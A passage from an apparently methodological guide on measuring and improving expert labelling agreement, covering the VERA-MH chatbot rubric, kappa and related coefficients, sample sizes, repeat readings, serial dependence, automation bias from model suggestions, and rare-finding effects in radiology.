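The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, because the gap remains when both studies use alpha. But the 0.77 somewhat overstates the raters' agreement. *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of the same study, gives separate figures for the five dimensions, and all are lower than the overall figure, ranging from 0.45 for supportive conversation to 0.74 for boundaries. Chatbots did better on some dimensions than on others, and a pooled coefficient counts the raters' shared recognition of this as agreement.

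The "Not Relevant" rule might also have inflated the result. If a clinician marked the first dimension "Not Relevant", the software filled in the other four automatically, so two clinicians who agreed that a user was not at risk matched five times from one decision. Bentley and colleagues tested this by removing the last four dimensions wherever any rater had triggered the rule. In a separate check, they weighted large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Both checks gave results between 0.76 and 0.81, so automatic matches were not the main explanation.

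The pilot and the validation study cannot separate the effect of the items from that of the training, because between the two studies the company rewrote the rubric, introduced three rounds of practice and began giving raters feedback after every 30 conversations. Of the six counsellors and therapists who started the training, only the four who agreed best with a psychologist's reference ratings went on to the validation study. Clinicians who had not been selected this way would probably agree less.

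In *VERA-MH*, a later description of the whole evaluation, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) credit the question-by-question format with making ratings more consistent. They cite the validation study, but everyone in that study used the same format, so it wasn't compared with any other.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) provides better evidence for concrete items. Two actors each played the patient in the same ten scenarios, consulting primary care physicians and two AI systems. The researchers assessed the consultations with a rubric written for each case and with general 1-to-5 ratings, then checked whether the physicians and AI systems ranked in the same order with both actors. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the case-specific categories scored between 0.545 and 0.915. Several of the general ratings were less reproducible. However,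 the case-specific rubrics and the general ratings covered partly different things. The order could also change between actors even if the ratings were consistent, because each actor had different conversations.

The effect of the raters' outlooks is just as hard to isolate. Clinicians at one company may share habits that the psychiatrists did not share, and the selection process could have removed anyone with a different view. The VERA-MH raters also read whole conversations, which give more information about the user than one message does. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to have both groups rate the same material with both rubrics.

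### Does a tight rubric just move the judgement to its authors?

The VERA-MH rubric largely settles such disagreements in advance, as its boundaries dimension illustrates. It rates failing to tell the user that they are talking to an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", which settles the question that divided the psychiatrists. A clinician who thinks like A and one who thinks like C would both notice the missing reminder, and the form would assign the same rating. Their agreement would show that they can apply the rule alike, but not whether they accept it.

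The language model GPT-4o, given the same items, matched the clinicians' majority ratings at 0.81, which also suggests that much of the judgement was already written into the form. It reached only 0.56 on the items about boundaries, either because it misapplied them or because the clinicians shared an understanding that the text didn't fully convey.

It therefore matters who writes the rubric. Spring Health built VERA-MH and employs both the raters and everyone who wrote the validation study, so it had an interest in a good result. Belli and colleagues accept that choosing what to measure is not neutral and that experts have yet to agree on best practice. They published the rubric and invited comments for 60 days from clinicians, people with lived experience and others. Outsiders could object, but the company decided which objections to act on.

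Broad scales have the same problem, because each rater applies a private rule that users of the data never see. Averaging can make this worse. A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3, which on the boundaries scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is "still mildly over-directive", and that may not resemble anything either of them read. A team needs to know what each rater's score meant before it can sensibly decide whether to average such scores or keep them separate.

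The objection is a good reason to publish a rubric and to describe its labels modestly. Agreement of 0.77 supports the claim "meets the VERA-MH criteria", but not the much larger claim "safe for suicidal users", because neither study compared its ratings with what happened to real people. Tight criteria also let a critic point to a particular line and argue that it is wrong.

### Piloting and revising a rubric

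Both studies suggest ways to find faults before they affect thousands of labels. The steps below apply once the team has decided what each label is for.

1. Split every criterion until each question concerns one thing. Then invent awkward items and check that each fits exactly one answer. A reply with no disclaimer and no diagnosis would have exposed the gap in the boundaries scale within minutes.

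2. Put the meaning into the label itself. "No foreseeable harm" is harder to misread than "5", both for raters and for whoever analyses the results a year later.

3. Choose pilot items that resemble the full collection, and include plenty of borderline ones. Physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies, so a pilot made up of easy cases will look better than it should. If several chatbots produced the material, include all of them. In the VERA-MH practice rounds, clinicians were less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies.

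4. Recruit at least three experts who differ in training or outlook, and ask them beforehand what they think a good answer must do. Have them rate alone, before any discussion. Add a question about their overall impression, because a form that regularly contradicts its users' own judgement may be leaving something out.

5. Examine each criterion separately, along with each rater's spread of scores. A respectable overall figure can hide a weak criterion. If one expert gives nearly everything the same score, find out why before calculating anything else.

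6. Go through the disagreements and ask each expert which words in the item and in the rubric led to their answer. Someone who overlooked a sentence may need practice. Two people who read a phrase differently need a clearer phrase, and two who imagined different users need more context. If they agree on all the facts and still differ, the team has a decision about values to make, and should record who made it and on what grounds.

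7. Test the revised rubric on new items, with at least one expert who took no part in the discussions. Otherwise the improvement may come from what the group remembers and not from what the rubric says. If the team drops raters who disagree, it should report how many it dropped and how it chose them.

8. Keep checking once the real labelling starts. Cumulative agreement in the VERA-MH study was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. A larger fall would be a reason to stop and find the criterion responsible.

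## Measuring how far experts agree

To measure agreement, a team needs only a second set of labels for the same items. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two experts chose the same label. That share can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the rest, as in the earlier example of chatbot replies that raters rarely flagged. Statisticians therefore use coefficients that correct for chance agreement.

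### Cohen's kappa with numbers

Suppose two radiologists label the same 100 scans as positive or negative for a disease. Both say positive on 10 scans and both say negative on 75. The first radiologist alone says positive on 5, and the second alone on 10. They agree on 85 scans, so their raw agreement is 0.85.

Reader 1 called 15% of the scans positive and reader 2 called 20% positive. If they had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would have said positive on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of scans and both negative on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.71. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

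kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48

As with the earlier coefficients, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The readers differed on 15% of the scans, about half the 29% expected from random labels.

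In another collection the disease is common, and the same readers again disagree on 15 scans out of 100.

| | Disease rare | Disease common |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 10 | 40 |
| Both negative | 75 | 45 |
| Only reader 1 positive | 5 | 5 |
| Only reader 2 positive | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Agreement on positives | 0.57 | 0.84 |
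| Agreement on negatives | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Kappa is lower for the rare disease because chance agreement is high, so the same 15 disagreements lower it more. The last two rows give agreement for each class. For positives, this is twice the number of cases both readers labelled positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they gave, or 20/35 when the disease is rare.

A veterinary example suggests that a low kappa can be a useful warning even when raw agreement is high, a combination some statisticians call a paradox. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, reanalysed the work of two specialists who had examined 60 dogs for an inherited eye abnormality and judged which were fit to breed. On the left eyes they agreed in 53 cases (88%), yet kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the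 counts so that both classes were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. But in the real data, eight left eyes were judged unfit by at least one specialist and only one of these by both, so the 88% figure hid poor agreement on the class that breeders most needed to know about.

Kappa depends on how common each class is, so a team that measures a kappa of 0.48 on one collection and 0.70 on another can't conclude that the second group of experts is better. The team should publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate agreement for each class.

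The counts also protect against selective reporting. Other measures of agreement define chance differently from kappa. If chance means tossing a fair coin for every scan, the rare-disease readers score 0.70. They score 0.79 on Gwet's AC1, which Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* as less sensitive to rare classes. A team could make the same labels look much more reliable by calculating all three measures and reporting the highest score, so it should choose its measure before it sees the results.

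### More experts, missing labels and measurements

Cohen's kappa handles only two experts. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any number of experts who sort items into unordered categories, but every item needs the same number of labels. Each item's score is the share of expert pairs that agree on it. If five experts split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. The average score over all the items is the observed agreement, and the overall frequency of each label gives the agreement expected by chance.

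Krippendorff's alpha, which both chatbot studies used, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It allows for missing labels and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) had four pathologists examine 50 breast cancer biopsies and score the rate of cell growth on a ten-level scale. Alpha was 0.20 when the researchers treated the levels as unrelated categories and 0.81 when they took the order into account. Fleiss's kappa ignores order, so it would have badly underestimated the pathologists' agreement.

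Alpha and Fleiss's kappa give almost the same value on complete data with unordered categories, but they differ when labels are missing. Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random from simulated data. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value on average, while Fleiss's kappa, which has to discard every item with a missing label, was off by more than 20%. Alpha may be less dependable if experts skip the items they find hardest, because the labels are then not missing at random.

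When a scan can show several findings at once, a team can calculate an agreement coefficient for each finding. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) shows how to split agreement on the whole set of findings into agreement on each one.

Measurements, such as the width of a nodule, call for the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions. Suppose one radiologist measures four nodules as 10, 14, 18 and 22 mm, and another measures each one as 3 mm wider. The version for consistency gives a perfect 1, as would an ordinary correlation coefficient, because both radiologists rank and space the nodules identically. The version for absolute agreement gives 0.86, because it counts the 3 mm gap as error. A project whose labels feed into a treatment threshold in millimetres needs the version for absolute agreement.

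The team also has to say whether its figure is for one expert's reading or the average of several. If single readings have reliability r and experts' errors are independent, the average of k readings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawing by language models, cites a collection of human-rated drawings in which single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39 and the average of eight had a reliability of 0.84. The lower figure applies to a dataset with one label per item.

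### Words for numbers

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On McHugh's later scale, nearly the same ranges are "minimal" and "moderate". Sylolypavan and colleagues used both scales when they compared the models trained on the Glasgow consultants' grades. For the same set of predictions, they described an average Cohen's kappa of 0.255 as "minimal" and a lower Fleiss's kappa of 0.236 as "fair", the more favourable label.

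*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* recounts McHugh's objection that "substantial" was a misleading word for 61% agreement in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. The caution is sensible, but a kappa of 0.61 means raw agreement higher than 61%, about 80% when there are two equally common classes.

The bands are conventions, and no experiment established that labels become usable at 0.61. Geijer and colleagues point out that the same level of agreement can be sufficient in one clinical setting and not in another. A team should work out which disagreements would matter for its own system. Radiologists' disagreement over whether a nodule is 5 or 6 mm wide may not matter in a tool that sorts urgent scans from routine ones, but could matter a great deal in one that decides who needs a biopsy.

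### The Glasgow consultants

The intensive-care study introduced earlier illustrates the uses and limits of these coefficients. Each of the 60 cases was a single hour from a patient's record, reduced to six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. Fleiss's kappa for the 11 consultants' grades was 0.383.

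The 11 models trained on those grades agreed even less on the outside patients, who came from a hospital in Bern. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so even the two models that agreed most were far from interchangeable. Other learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm is unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

Two of the consultants, C2 and C8, seem to have drawn the lines between grades in different places. C2 gave the middle grade, C, to 2 of the 60 cases and the most severe grade, E, to 6, while C8 gave C to 22 cases and E to only 1. Models could reproduce each consultant's grades fairly well, which suggests that both applied a steady rule, but the two consultants' models agreed with each other at only 0.27. A low coefficient therefore need not mean that either consultant was careless.

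Many projects would settle such differences by deferring to the most senior doctor. Sylolypavan and colleagues couldn't tell who was senior because the data were anonymous, so they tested indirectly whether the group contained a "super expert" whose judgement could serve as the standard. They reasoned that if super experts existed, the models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades should also do best on the Bern patients. The correlation between the two kinds of performance was 0.51, which they judged too weak to support the idea.

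This test can't settle whether a super expert exists, though the study gives no reason to assume that one does. With only 11 consultants, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. When the researchers repeated the analysis on five hours of readings per patient, the correlation was 0.64 with one set of cut-offs and −0.51 with another. The test also depends on the best doctor's rule being easy for a model to learn, but an outstanding clinician might weigh the six numbers in ways that no model could learn from 60 examples.

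Another common remedy is to take the majority's label. The researchers trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and another on the votes of only those whose grades a model could reproduce well (an internal score above 0.7). On the Bern records, the first model scored an F1 of 0.254 and the second scored 0.438. The version of F1 they used equals the share of records that the model got right.

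Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that projects should check whether each expert's labels are learnable before combining them. The improvement is large, but the scoring makes it hard to interpret. Only an A counted as a prediction of discharge and only an E as a prediction of death, so every B, C or D counted as a mistake. Half the patients left alive, so a model that gave everyone an A would have scored 0.50, higher than either of these scores.

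Models score higher if they give extreme grades more often. C2 and C4, two of the consultants whose grades were easiest to reproduce, also had the models that correctly identified the most live discharges. Some of the selective model's advantage may therefore come from giving more As. When the researchers also counted middling grades as predictions of discharge in the analysis of five-hour records, the selective model was only slightly ahead.

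Sixty cases are also very few for learning five grades, particularly when the consultants rarely used E. The Glasgow data did not include patient outcomes, so nobody could check the consultants' grades against them. The study gives teams a reason to look at whose labels go into a vote, but it doesn't justify excluding a doctor because a small model failed to imitate them.

### Specialists and residents reading heart traces

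An emergency medicine study allows a cleaner comparison because it measured agreement and also had an outside check. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026) gave 36 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to five emergency specialists and five residents, who are doctors still training in the specialty. Every recording came from a patient who later had emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The angiography found a blocked artery in 24 cases. The doctors saw only the recording and a one-line description of a patient at moderate risk, and answered yes or no.

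| | Fleiss's kappa (95% interval) | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 0.399 (0.226 to 0.555) | 75.0% |
| Five residents | 0.086 (−0.044 to 0.211) | 58.3% |
| All ten doctors | 0.119 (0.024 to 0.214) | not reported |

The residents' interval includes zero, so their agreement may have been no better than chance. The specialists agreed with each other more, and the two intervals don't overlap. The figure for all ten doctors is far below the specialists' figure, which implies that a specialist and a resident picked at random agreed hardly more often than chance. Researchers who recruited "ten emergency doctors" and reported only the pooled 0.119 would not discover that half of the doctors agreed with each other much more consistently.

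In this case the group that agreed more was also right more often, but only by six recordings. The specialists' majority vote still missed 8 of the 24 blockages and raised only one false alarm, a bias toward missing blockages that kappa does not measure.

Some of those misses may come from the wording of the question. The doctors had to say whether the recording showed a blockage "causing a STEMI", a type of heart attack that doctors recognise by a particular pattern on the recording. The angiography results also included blockages that don't produce that pattern, so a specialist could have answered the question correctly as worded and still been marked wrong.

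### What the coefficients leave open

Low agreement shows that labels depend on who gives them, but it doesn't show who is wrong. In the rare-disease example, the table would be the same whether reader 1 was right about all 15 disputed scans, reader 2 was, or each was right about some. Kowalska and colleagues likewise note that kappa can be low because one examiner is accurate and the other isn't, or because neither is. Statistical models can estimate each expert's error rate from the pattern of labels, but only with further assumptions.

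Experts may disagree without any of them being wrong. An item may be ambiguous, or the experts may have been answering different questions, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about what a chatbot should do for its users. The direction of the disagreements can suggest the cause. If reader 2 nearly always says positive when two readers disagree, the two probably have different thresholds, and a clearer definition may help. If each reader says positive equally often in those cases, lapses of attention or hard items are more likely causes.

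High agreement, in turn, doesn't show that the labels are correct. Suppose 12 of the 75 scans that both radiologists called negative show early disease. The table doesn't change, and kappa is still 0.48. Even with a kappa of 1, both readers could have missed all 12. In the electrocardiogram study, Akar and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 every recording five times, and its answers agreed with one another more than the specialists' did (0.494). But its majority answer was right on 66.7% of the recordings, the same score as answering yes every time, while the specialists scored 75.0%.

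James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified instructions can also inflate agreement, and that tight deadlines may do the same by encouraging superficial judgements.

Perfect agreement sometimes provides almost no information. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a pilot test of a psychiatric care checklist in which eight raters gave identical answers to five questions on all 20 occasions. Kappa could not be calculated for these questions because chance agreement was also 100%. The raters may have been excellent, or the test may never have included a case that called for a different answer. On another question, a few raters' answers differed, and raw agreement was 97% but kappa was 0.027.

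### How many items and how many experts

A coefficient from a small sample is only a rough estimate, so a team should report a 95% interval with it. For Cohen's kappa, *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* gives an approximate margin on either side of:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / (n(1 − c)²)]

p is raw agreement, c is chance agreement and n is the number of items. With 100 scans, the interval is 0.24 to 0.72 for the rare disease and 0.56 to 0.84 for the common one. The rare-disease readers' agreement could be anything from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

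Turned round, the formula gives the number of items that both readers must label for a chosen margin:

| Margin on kappa | Disease rare (kappa 0.48) | Disease common (kappa 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 146 | 49 |
| ±0.10 | 583 | 196 |
| ±0.05 | 2,330 | 784 |

In *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) reach the same figure, 784. They also calculate that a study needs 503 items for an 80% chance of showing that kappa exceeds 0.60 when its true value is 0.70. Estimating an intraclass correlation of 0.70 to within ±0.05 requires 401 items when two readers make the measurements.

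Few projects can afford hundreds of extra expert readings for every category. For many of them, 200 double-labelled items is a reasonable aim, which gives a margin of about ±0.10 in the common-disease example and ±0.17 in the rare one. A sample of 50 can reveal very poor agreement but can't distinguish mediocre agreement from good. The team should choose the items at random. If a random sample would contain only a handful of cases from a rare class, the team can add more, provided it reports their results separately, because a kappa from the enriched sample doesn't describe the whole collection.

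Comparing two experts can reveal disagreement, but it gives little information about their profession as a whole. If they differ, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of three raters and 30 varied items for an intraclass correlation, but the margins above show how imprecise an estimate from so few items can be. A team that wants its result to apply to radiologists in general should use more than three raters, from different hospitals and with different amounts of experience.

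Extra items can't fully make up for too few experts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item are needed for dependable comparisons. For a dataset of toxic language, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items. Such datasets typically have large pools of raters, while hardly any medical project could hire 20 specialists per scan. But the reason for the increase applies to specialists too. One strict reader affects every item they label, and adding items won't average that out.

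A pilot can help set the number of labels per item. PainterBench has raters complete the full procedure on 30 drawings. Their ratings are used to estimate the reliability of a single rating, and then to calculate how many ratings are needed for an average with a reliability of at least 0.75. The calculation uses the lower end of the estimate's interval, which is a wise precaution because, by the averaging formula given earlier, a single-rating reliability of 0.39 requires five ratings but 0.20 requires twelve.

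When more than two experts label the items, bootstrapping gives the safest confidence interval for an agreement coefficient. A computer draws items at random from the labelled set, allowing repeats and keeping each item's labels together, until it has a new set of the same size. It then recalculates the coefficient and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zapf and colleagues found that the standard formula for Fleiss's kappa usually produced intervals that were too narrow, while bootstrapped intervals were close to correct.

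If a collection includes several images of each patient, the computer should draw patients instead of images. Two scans of the same person tend to resemble each other, and treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Because the panel of experts stays fixed, this kind of interval shows how much the coefficient might change with different scans, but not with different radiologists.

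## Testing whether one expert's labels stay the same

Two experts may disagree because each consistently applies a different rule, or because each one's answers vary from day to day. To find out which, a team has to show the same expert the same item again. Intra-rater agreement measures how consistently one labeller gives the same item the same label on a second occasion, and it would be perfect if experts were neutral sensors.

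### The same biopsies, nine months later

Forty-nine pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, using one glass slide per biopsy, and diagnosed the same slides again at least nine months later. They chose among invasive cancer, ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and benign tissue without atypia.

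| Diagnosis | Agreement of one pathologist with their own earlier reading | Agreement between different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

The pathologists agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with their colleagues. If each had followed a fixed personal rule, the middle column would be close to 100%, however much they differed from one another. Much of the disagreement between them therefore probably comes from variation within each person, which hiring a single pathologist would hide but not remove.

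Few people would remember a slide after nine months, so memory is unlikely to have inflated these figures. But a pathologist's standards can change in that time, and the percentages don't separate such lasting changes from random variation.

Having a second pathologist read the cases usually improves labels more than having the first one read them again, because only a different person can expose a habit peculiar to the first. Repeat readings by the same pathologist are most useful for measuring that pathologist's consistency on a sample of cases.

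### Changes between neighbouring categories

Labels are especially unstable when categories divide something continuous. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (Bible, Qi and Toyoura, 2026) describes a project that sorts webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by visibility into Perfect, Clear, Cloudy and Obscured, with Bad for unusable frames. One of the three researchers labelled the reference set that the project compared its other labellers against. Three months later, the same researcher relabelled 232 frames and changed 54% of the labels.

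Most of the changes that can be placed on the scale were small. Of the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% got labels at most one class apart, and 89% were rated good (Perfect or Clear) both times or poor both times. These percentages exclude the other 71 frames, which the researcher presumably marked Bad at least once. Moves into or out of that class may account for much of the 54%.

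The project's 22 labellers, nearly all students, matched the reference about as well as the researcher matched their own earlier labels. The labellers' votes were within one class of the reference 95% of the time and agreed with it on good versus poor 90% of the time. Disagreeing with the reference is therefore weak evidence that they were careless.

Bible and colleagues recommend categories no finer than the measured agreement supports. They also suggest that a future version could ask for a visibility estimate from 0 to 100 and derive the classes afterwards, which would preserve the difference between a near miss and a large change. But merging categories can lose information, as it did with the mushrooms. Combining atypia with benign tissue would probably raise the pathologists' agreement but remove a distinction that doctors use to decide how closely to monitor a patient.

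### The previous image

An expert's answer can also depend on what they looked at a moment earlier. *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 15 radiologists at a conference, 13 of whom finished. Each radiologist saw a blurred grey shape, standing in for a lesion, on a section of a real mammogram for half a second. After a patch of visual noise, the radiologist used arrow keys to adjust a second shape until it matched the first. The shapes came from a loop of 147, each slightly different from its neighbours, and appeared in random order over 255 trials.

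The radiologists' answers shifted towards the previous shape by about 13% of the difference between that shape and the current one. If the previous shape was ten steps away on the loop, the answer moved by about 1.3 steps. The radiologists also mistook a shape for the previous shape's type 8% more often than chance. The researchers ran the same analysis on the next shape, which the radiologists had not yet seen, and found no such shift. Eleven students showed almost the same effect, so expertise did not obviously reduce it.

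The pull from the previous image is real but modest. It was far smaller than the radiologists' average error from all causes, which was 9.2 steps, and it occurred only when successive shapes were fairly similar and appeared near each other.

Radiologists at work judge real lesions and look for longer than half a second. Manassi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the pull towards earlier images persists in a reading room, and they cite experiments in which longer viewing pushed judgements away from earlier images. In *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram* (2023), Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues found a similar pull with realistic computer-generated mammograms, but their 80 participants were not experts.

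If all labellers work through a collection in the same order, the previous image biases their labels in the same direction, and they agree on the same mistakes. An easy remedy is to give each labeller a different random order. The previous image still affects every label, but the effect differs between labellers, so averaging their labels can reduce it.

### Suggestions from a model

Many labelling tools show a model's proposed answer and ask the expert to confirm or correct it. A software suggestion affects the expert's label much more than the previous image does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram appeared with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have encouraged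 trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best but still chose the right category only 45.5% of the time. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five of them, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate.

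The two columns compare different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to judge. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided this problem by having ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme assess the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

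Readers sometimes did better with the tool even when its suggestions were wrong. On 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did when the tool displayed three marks. The tool had scored those marks 10 and 35 out of 100, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

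Readers flagged fewer patients the second time in both sets of cases, so a general reluctance to flag anything could explain part of the change. The size of that part is unknown because the study had no second group that read the cases twice without the tool. Still, a fall of 32 percentage points is large, and it fits what Dratsch and colleagues found.

Showing experts a model's suggestions is particularly risky when their labels will later be used to score that model. If readers overlook the same cancers as a tool, its misses will be counted as correct answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions can inflate a model's score. They had crowd workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, either alone or with suggested labels from the language model GPT-4. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's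 was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own answers were the same.

With the suggestions, all five workers also agreed with each other more often, because they had all seen the same one. A high kappa or alpha is therefore poor evidence of reliability when labellers saw the same suggestions.

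Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also used crowd workers. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to type the right ones. The second group made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. Such findings may not carry over to specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues leave that question to later research.

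Suggested labels are meant to save time, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Schroeder's crowd workers were no faster with them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 university volunteers, who were also not experts, to mark events in surveillance videos. Pre-filled labels cut the average time by 23% and increased agreement between volunteers. The volunteers accepted only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged, so they were not simply approving every suggestion, but their edited labels may still have been closer to the suggestions than labels made from scratch would have been.

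A project might reasonably accept some of this influence in its training data if the suggestions are usually right and expert time is short, but it should not accept it in the labels used to test the model.

### Rare findings

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 breast imaging specialists at a US hospital. The researchers spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the scans the specialists read showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers.

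Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of which were cancer cases, in one sitting. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the test session, although that difference could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six.

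The radiologists also knew that the second session was a test, so the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment that supports their explanation. People searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

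The pattern suggests that rarity changes an expert's threshold for saying yes, so the labels depend on how common cancer is in the batch as well as on each scan. If its radiologists behaved like those in the clinic, a project that labels 10,000 consecutive screening scans, 100 of them with cancer, might record 30 of those 100 as healthy. A project that fills half of each batch with cancers would probably miss a smaller share of them and might collect more false alarms.

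Teams can change the mix of positives and negatives without meaning to. When a model chooses the items, as in active learning, the share of positives may change from one round to the next, and the experts' threshold may change with it. Removing easy negatives can still leave positives rare. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers on the mammogram study, points out that removing half of a screening workload would only raise the share of scans with disease from about 0.4% to 0.8%. A team should keep the mix as steady as it can and publish it with the labels.

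### Running the test

Before labelling starts, the team picks 100 or 200 items at random to show each expert twice. The second copy needs a new file name and should appear weeks or months after the first, in a different part of the sequence. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and dates of birth, and no radiologist reported noticing one. The experts should agree to the procedure in advance and know that some items will repeat, but not which ones.

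Each expert labels the items in their own random order, and the software records the time and position of every label. It should save the expert's answer before displaying any model output. If the team wants to use model suggestions, it can show them afterwards and store the revised answer separately, which also lets it measure how often the suggestions change an expert's mind. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, gives trainee radiologists similar advice for their clinical work and calls it "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. He is a breast radiologist writing from experience and reports no trial of the method.

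Repeats under identical conditions can't reveal an influence that acts both times. A radiologist who sees the same wrong suggestion in March and in June may give the same wrong answer twice. To test for such an influence, the team has to change the condition between showings. It could randomly choose half of the repeats to show with a suggestion, show the other half without one, and compare how many labels change in each half. The half without suggestions serves as the comparison group that the British mammogram study lacked.

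Experts can also drift, gradually becoming stricter or more lenient. Bible and colleagues mixed their reference frames in throughout the project, as about one in ten items, so that they could compare agreement across sessions. Showing items in random order allows another check, which requires no extra labelling. If a radiologist calls 20% of scans positive in the first month and 30% in the fourth, the difference is unlikely to come from the scans, because each month's batch is a random sample of the same collection.

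The direction of the changes can suggest their cause, as can the direction of disagreements between two experts. If 12 labels change and 10 of them go from "no" to "yes", the imbalance suggests drift, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

### From changed labels to an error rate

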